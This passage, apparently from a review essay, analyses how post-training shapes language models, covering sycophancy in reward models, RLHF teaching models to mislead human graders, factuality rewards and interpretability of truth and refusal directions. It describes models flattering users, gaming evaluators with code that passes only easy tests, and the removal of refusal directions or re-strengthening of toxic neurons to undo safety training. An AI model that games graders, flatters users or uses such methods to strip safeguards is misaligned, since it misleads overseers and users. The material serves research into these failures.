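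The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time, though part of that figure probably reflects a preference for detail. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 according to another reward model. Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

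Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes answers better or only more convincing. They trained one 7B model to answer two-option questions about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to solve programming problems. People then judged answers the models gave before and after RLHF, using 250 questions per task. Those judging the story answers had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers judging the code had ten minutes per answer and could run it.

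| Task | Reward during training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of human judgments on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The programming model learned to write tangled code that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, it did improve, and the models misled people far less often.

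The story results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward model never received the story, and that the model in training received so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. In the setup with general preferences, they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study.

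*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original authors, who say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either. That is a fair point about human graders, since the stories average about 5,000 tokens and few people could read that much in three minutes. But withholding the story means the experiment tests what happens when the grader can't check the answer, rather than RLHF in general. The corrected version gave the story to the reward model and the model in training at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the 23-point gain came from better grading.

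A commercial product provided a clearer example. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and it did well on the company's standard tests, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *GPT-5s are alive*.

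### Newer measurements of sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim doesn't warrant it. It first measures how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies, whether or not the agreement was appropriate. In Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

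Much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. The datasets differed most on users' invalid moral claims, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. It therefore matters a great deal who grades the responses and under what instructions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the case against human feedback, but even a weak preference in the data can have a large effect on a model. Reward models usually treat the log odds of a preference as a difference in reward, so odds of 35.5 to 24.9 correspond to a difference of about 0.355. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would multiply the odds of giving the more agreeable reply rather than the other by $e^{3.55}$, or about 35. Real training stops short of that optimum, and agreeableness is only one of many things that affect a reward model's scores.

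The effect they measured in training was much smaller. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a language model as the grader, using instructions that either emphasised or suppressed a value such as empathy. In one set of instructions, they told the grader to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, models trained with the values emphasised agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained with them suppressed. The researchers had picked the 20 values most likely to show an effect, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions.

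Placing a short profile of the user before the question, which involves no training, caused a larger increase in inappropriate agreement, averaging 7.0 points across 14 models. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so at least one developer has almost eliminated the behaviour on this test, but it remains common elsewhere. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

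### Rewarding facts that a program has checked

If a property resists post-training because the grader can't check it, it should improve once the grader can. Bias and robustness do improve in narrow cases. Sun and colleagues cut implicit bias by more than half with 431 examples aimed at one ambiguity, and Howe and colleagues greatly improved resistance to a known attack with 1,000 attacked examples. Factual accuracy is a harder test of this explanation because the grader has to look things up.

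*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) automated this for biographies of 355 well-known people. The model wrote ten versions of each, a program called FActScore split them into short claims and checked each one, and preference training favoured the more accurate versions. In *FLAME* (2024), this kind of training made biographies more accurate when both answers in a pair were the model's own. Preferred answers from a version of the model that could consult documents were more accurate, but training on them made the model hallucinate more, probably because they contained facts it hadn't learned. The gains also tend to be narrow. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), nearly every preference method improved biographies, but nearly all did poorly on other kinds of question.

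Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, moved the checking into reinforcement learning. They first found that two reasoning models hallucinated more than comparable models without reasoning, by 10 and 13 points. They suspect that training on mathematics and code neglects facts, which is what the training-signal explanation would predict. Their own reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}],$$

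where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that a web search supports. A language model judges the last term.

Each term blocks a way of gaming the others. Precision alone would give full marks to an answer with one safe claim and only 80% to an answer with 40 correct claims out of 50. The first term gives them 0.50 and 0.78, and the second rewards detail further. The third guards against answers that are detailed and accurate but useless. For example, when asked about Leon Wildes, an early version of the model identified him as an immigration lawyer and then recited correct facts about immigration law.

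Speed was the other obstacle. The standard checker took about two minutes per answer, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds. On six benchmarks, the trained model's precision was on average 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and its answers contained 23% more correct claims. A language model used as a judge rated them better than the original model's answers more than half the time. So the answers became more accurate without becoming less detailed or helpful, at least by these measures. But the benchmarks use much the same kind of checker as the reward, so some of the gain could come from the model learning to satisfy the checker.

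Two other rewards are simpler, and neither is designed to teach the model new facts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise, and uses a KL penalty to preserve other abilities. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by rewarding facts that the base model has already stated correctly.

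### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five factuality methods and then trained Llama-3.1-8B Instruct with each. They call Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method FactGRPO. KnowRL and FAITH use rewards designed for short questions.

| Training | SimpleQA accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Precision in biographies | Supported claims per biography |
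|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

None of these methods made the model substantially more factual. FAITH's high precision comes from answering in about one word. FLAME's gain in accuracy was reproduced in its original setup, with a 70B model, but its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with those of a conventionally trained version, compared with a published figure of 51.2%.

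This is a serious challenge to the published gains, but it doesn't refute Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, using small add-on matrices. In their reproduction of the original setup, they gave FactGRPO a tenth of the published number of updates. They also argue that the FactGRPO reward encourages true but irrelevant claims, but their biography results show little sign of this. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.4 for the untrained model and 1.1 for FactGRPO.

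Checking quality is probably a bigger problem. Among claims that two of the researchers agreed on, 97% of the checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A true claim counts as false if the search finds no support for it, so training can discourage a model from stating obscure facts it knows. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points, nearly as much as the improvement Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report. A grader with web search can check more claims than one without it, but its labels are least reliable for the obscure facts that models most need help with.

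### How much one reward can teach

Even a perfect grader tells the model very little at a time. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) compares the information in the two kinds of training. For a demonstration $y$, it is the length of the shortest description of the answer under the model, roughly $-\log_2 \pi(y \mid x)$ bits. For reinforcement learning with $k$ attempts at a prompt, the useful part is at most

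$$k\,H(R) \text{ bits}, \qquad H(R) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the chance that an attempt earns the reward.

A 300-token demonstration contains 300 bits if the model gives each token a probability of one half. Eight attempts graded pass or fail provide at most 8 bits, when half of them succeed, and about 0.65 bits when 1% do. But most of the 300 bits concern wording that doesn't matter, and nothing in the demonstration marks which parts do. A reward contains less information, but all of it is about what the grader values. The paper suggests that this is why reinforcement learning works better than SFT when training can change only a few parameters.

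The difference between demonstrations and rewards matters much more for facts than for refusal. Whether to decline a particular request is a yes-or-no question, so one reward is enough to identify the right answer. A birthday, by contrast, has 365 possible dates. A demonstration that gives the date provides $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits, about 2,000 times as much information as learning that one guess was wrong ($\log_2(365/364) \approx 0.004$ bits).

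Checking claims separately could help, since 30 yes-or-no verdicts can carry up to 30 bits. But a reward that uses only the number of supported claims out of 30 has 31 possible values, so it carries less than 5 bits. It also doesn't identify which claims were wrong.

### What better grading can't fix

Even a perfect fact-checker can reward a right answer only when the model gives one, which it rarely does for a fact it never learned. Better grading can therefore help the model recall more reliably the facts it sometimes gets right, or teach it to leave out claims it is unsure of, but it adds new facts very slowly.

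Answers to adversarial prompts are often easy to judge. A grader would usually recognise detailed instructions for a crime at once, however strange the prompt that produced them. But it can't penalise the answer to a prompt that never appears in training.

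## What changes inside the model?

Post-training seems to preserve most of the mechanisms a model uses to judge facts but change those that control refusal. The evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal states and check whether its answers change. This evidence is stronger for facts than for refusal, because researchers have little to measure in a base model that rarely refuses.

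### Three tools

Each layer of a model computes a vector (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B) for every token in the prompt, using only that token and the ones before it. Researchers can record any of these vectors and replace it with another.

Patching means copying a vector from one run into another. Suppose a model correctly judges that "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Seattle is in France" is false. We run the Seattle sentence again, but replace the vector at the city's name in one layer with the matching vector from the Paris run. If the answer changes to "true", that vector carried information the answer depends on.

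Another tool finds a direction that tracks a concept. We record the vectors for many true statements and many false ones, then subtract one average from the other:

$$t = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{true}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{false}).$$

Differences between individual statements mostly average out, leaving whatever consistently separates the two groups, which may not be truth. If the true statements were also longer, $t$ would partly track length.

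To find out whether the model uses the direction, researchers add it to the model's state or remove it:

$$h \to h + \lambda t, \qquad h \to h - (h\cdot\hat t)\,\hat t,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $\hat t$ is $t$ scaled to length 1. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat t = (1, 0)$, removal leaves $(0, 4)$. Removal tests whether a behaviour needs the direction, and addition tests whether the direction is enough to cause it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to −1 for opposites.

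### Facts and truth

Du and colleagues used these tools to compare the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Meta's Instruct version and an SFT version from the Tülu 3 project. They ran similar tests on Mistral 7B.

To map where the models keep facts, they took pairs of statements like the two about France and patched each layer and token separately. After each patch, they recorded

$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{"TRUE"})}{P(\text{"FALSE"})}.$$

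In both the base and Instruct models, the vectors that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt. Across seven datasets, the base model's map of where vectors mattered had a correlation of 0.98 or higher with the Instruct model's, and about the same with the SFT model's. One dataset contained facts from the SFT training data, so the similarity isn't limited to facts that were absent from post-training.

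These correlations are less impressive than they look. The two statements in a pair are identical up to the subject, so patching a token before the subject can't change anything, and information about the subject has to pass through later tokens to reach the answer. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of the scale to zero before comparing the maps, which hides small differences. Some locations still differed by as much as half the scale. Comparing these maps with one from an unrelated model would show how much of the agreement comes from the task.

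Patching between models provides better evidence. Vectors from the base model almost always worked when patched into the post-trained model, but the reverse patch often failed. So post-training kept the old representations of facts usable and developed new ones that the base model can't use.

The truth direction changed very little. Du and colleagues used it as a probe to classify statements as true or false, training each probe on five kinds of statement and testing it on a sixth. They also added or subtracted the direction to flip the model's answers. They ran all the tests on the Instruct model. In the table, a flipping score of 0 means no effect and 1 means the largest possible change in the answer's probability.

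| Statements tested | Accuracy, Instruct probe | Accuracy, base probe | Flipping, Instruct direction | Flipping, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
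| Assorted facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe was within four points of the Instruct model's probe in accuracy on every dataset, and more accurate on three of the six. Its direction also flipped the Instruct model's answers about as well as the Instruct probe's direction did. The flips are causal evidence that a direction learned in pretraining still affects the Instruct model's judgments. But the statements were simple, and judging a statement is a different task from recalling an obscure date.

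A base model can represent the truth and still answer wrongly. Laubrock tested six model families on statements with and without negation. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until they were post-trained. To find where the improvement came from, Laubrock copied internal states between versions of the same model. From the middle layers onward, it came from the states at the tokens after the statement, where the model computes its answer. In earlier layers, the states for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models examined.

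Post-training can therefore raise a factual score by connecting information the model already has to its answers, but it can also connect them wrongly. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a fine-tuning dataset. The model became better at identifying AI text in newspapers and textbooks, but on chat messages it began to label human text as AI and AI text as human. The results of probes on the texts themselves changed little.

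Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. Entropy neurons make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain the change.

### What controls refusal

The idea of a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

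Du and colleagues tested whether this direction, like the truth direction, was already present in the base model. For each version of Llama-3.1-8B, they calculated the direction as the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, then tried it on the other versions. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, with 100 prompts of each kind.

| Model tested | Direction from | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
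|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No change | 21 | 1 |
| Base | Base | 17 | 59 |
| SFT | No change | 99 | 1 |
| SFT | SFT | 79 | 100 |
| SFT | Base | 99 | 85 |
| Instruct | No change | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1 | 100 |
| Instruct | SFT | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct | Base | 95 | 8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction nearly eliminated refusal, while removing the base model's hardly affected it. The two directions also had very low cosine similarity.

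The main weakness is that the base model's direction may mostly reflect the subject matter of the requests rather than refusal. The direction is the average difference between the model's states for harmful and harmless requests, and the base model refused only 21% of the harmful ones. The Instruct model refused nearly all of them, so its direction reflects both subject matter and refusal. The two directions could therefore differ simply because they measure different things.

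The table supports this concern. Removing the base model's direction from the base model itself reduced refusals only from 21 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the direction doesn't control refusal in the model it came from, its failure in the Instruct model isn't very informative. The direction still has some connection to refusal, since adding it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

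*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found a similar pattern in the OLMo models. The study detected no working refusal direction in the base model but found one after SFT, and later training largely preserved that direction.

A base model may still be able to refuse even if researchers can't find a refusal direction in it. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model's direction also controlled refusal in the base model. Du and colleagues found that directions from base models transferred poorly to chat models in these two families. A likely reason for the difference is that chat models refuse often enough to give a clean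 estimate of the direction.

LLaMA 1 7B, the oldest model, behaved differently. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing a direction didn't stop it from refusing. Its refusals were short and blunt, and adding the base model's own direction often made it claim that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Its pretraining data predates ChatGPT, whereas the newer models may have learned chatbot-style refusals from ChatGPT's output on the web. Developers may also have filtered the newer models' pretraining data or added synthetic text. LLaMA 1 is less capable too, so Kissane and colleagues can't say which difference matters.

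A base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. In one test, reported in the discussion below the article, a 12B Pythia model refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and 100% when the prompt described a helpful, polite assistant. So the 21% that Du and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B depends partly on the prompt they used.

It seems most likely that base models can already refuse and that post-training strengthens, and sometimes rebuilds, the link between a harmful request and a refusal. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models fit this account because they still recognised harm but refused less.

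### Several directions with a common part

"Refusal" covers many behaviours, such as declining to help with a crime or saying that a question is incomplete. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate activation direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of vague or impossible requests.

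Yet adding almost any of these directions made the model refuse more and more requests, harmless as well as harmful, until it refused nearly everything. The style of refusal varied. Some directions led the model to cite the law or possible harm, and others led it to mention that it wasn't human or to express confusion.

A little geometry shows how directions can differ and still do the same job. Suppose each direction has length 1, with a component of 0.71 along a common direction and the rest perpendicular to it. If the remaining parts of two directions are unrelated, their cosine similarity is

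$$0.71 \times 0.71 \approx 0.5.$$

Adding either one pushes the model equally far along the common direction, so both increase refusal.

Joad and colleagues found evidence for such a common component. Removing a direction calculated from one category usually stopped only a minority of refusals across a mixed set, while removing one calculated from all the categories stopped between 70% and 87%. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break an internal state into many features, only a few of them active at once. A core group of features appeared across the categories of refusal, and others were specific to a style or subject. Joad and colleagues removed directions to test whether those directions are relevant to refusal, and they don't claim to have identified the mechanism that produces it.

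The common component even extends to admitting ignorance. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared requests the model should decline because it lacks the knowledge, such as the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, with requests it should decline for safety, such as a real person's private number. Each of the 213 sets of prompts also included two similar requests that the model should answer.

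In six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction, but this isn't separate evidence. They define the common direction as the one halfway between the two, so this figure follows from the cosine similarity:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.70}{2}} \approx 0.92.$$

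A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 81% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in its last layers. Many of the knowledge prompts contain invented names, so a simpler explanation for the asymmetry may be that the second probe learned to detect those names, which would not help it identify safety refusals.

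The overlap means that training one kind of refusal could affect the other. When Son and colleagues trained models on both kinds, teaching knowledge refusals before safety refusals preserved general ability. The reverse order produced high rates of safety refusal but made the models much worse at answering factual questions.

### Toxic features that training bypassed

Preference training can also reduce harmful output without making the model refuse. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO made GPT-2 medium, a small early model, less toxic. They concentrated on its feed-forward layers. Each neuron $i$ in these layers has a key $k_i$, which determines how strongly it activates, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the model's state:

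$$\text{output} = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the state entering the layer, and $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most neurons almost inactive. Some of the values make insults and swear words more likely.

DPO reduced the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic values hardly changed. Their cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99, as it was for every other part of the model. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in $x$ that made the toxic neurons activate less. When Lee and colleagues strengthened the keys of just seven toxic neurons, the score went back up to 0.458. They conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. They suspect that the KL penalty encourages many small changes over a few large ones.

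Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, revised part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In four pretrained models, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average levels after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these activations, this change should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did. It produced 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

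The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved the model's state away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. Copying over only the shifts away from toxicity reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeded it in the other two models. The larger effect isn't surprising, since this test left out the neurons that worked against the reduction.

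The experiment with seven neurons still shows that toxic features survive DPO and can produce toxic text again, but not that DPO worked by suppressing those neurons. GPT-2 medium was also a misleading model to start from, because toxic neurons mattered more in it than in any of the other three models.

### When more truthful answers weaken refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that refusal and factual accuracy can interfere with each other, which suggests that they don't rely on entirely separate parts of a model. They trained a very small add-on to Llama-3-8B Instruct on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions to find a direction associated with false answers. They then pushed the model away from that direction with increasing strength.

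| Strength of push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Accuracy rose by about 12 points, while harmful answers on AdvBench rose by 74. Small pushes had little effect on either. Two published methods for making models more truthful also increased both accuracy and harmful answers.

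To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues disabled the model's attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, one at a time. For each head, they measured how much disabling it lowered the log probability of a wrong answer and of a right one:

$$C = \text{drop}_{\text{wrong}} - \text{drop}_{\text{right}}.$$

A positive score means that the head favours the wrong answer. The same method identified heads that favour refusals over harmful answers, and many heads appeared on both lists. Interfering with the 20 heads that overlapped most made the model give harmful answers far more often.

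A strong push can disrupt a model in many ways, so a random push of the same size might also weaken refusal. Accuracy rose, which suggests that the model wasn't simply broken, but testing random directions would make the result more convincing. Two properties could also share an attention head without sharing a feature, since one head can carry many kinds of information.

Mahmoud and colleagues relied on this last point to develop a remedy. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the refusal features in the shared heads from the features linked to false answers. During fine-tuning, they subtracted from each gradient $g$ the part that would change the refusal features:

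$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g).$$

After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, the protected version gave harmful answers to 0.6% of AdvBench requests, compared with 2.9% after ordinary LoRA training and 9.2% after another version of ordinary SFT. It also answered slightly more of the common-sense questions correctly than the LoRA version did (82.7% against 80.8%). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the protected version's training used 200 harmful prompts.

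The trade-off may depend on how a model becomes more truthful. Mahmoud and colleagues' push made the model give more correct answers but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests. Son and colleagues' results suggest that teaching a model to admit ignorance could make it safer, because this strengthens its tendency to decline to answer. Neither study compared the two approaches.

### Simple directions and complex computations

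The fact that adding or removing one vector can switch refusal on or off doesn't show that refusal is superficial. Truth has a direction too, and a model's judgments of truth depend on a great deal of knowledge from pretraining.

A direction $r$ gives a score

$$s(x) = r \cdot f(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $f$ is everything the model computes up to that layer. The last step is a simple weighted sum, but $f$ can be extremely complicated. A chess program may also reduce its view of a position to one number, which doesn't make its chess superficial.

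The refusal vector also does not specify when to refuse. Adding it to every prompt makes the model refuse almost everything. To refuse only harmful requests, the model has to recognise them, which it does in $f$. Finding one direction does not show that refusal has only one mechanism, because subtracting two averages always gives a single vector, even when the behaviour has several causes, as the 11 categories of refusal show.

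Better evidence that refusal training is shallow comes from the finding that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and from the experiment that retrained only the output matrix. But even a simple change can be far from the output. Sun and colleagues reduced implicit bias most by changing how the early layers represented race.

The direction experiments show that switching refusal off takes little information. A direction is a vector, and one with 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. This helps explain why fine-tuning can weaken refusal so quickly, even though recognising a harmful request may depend on much of what the model learned in pretraining.
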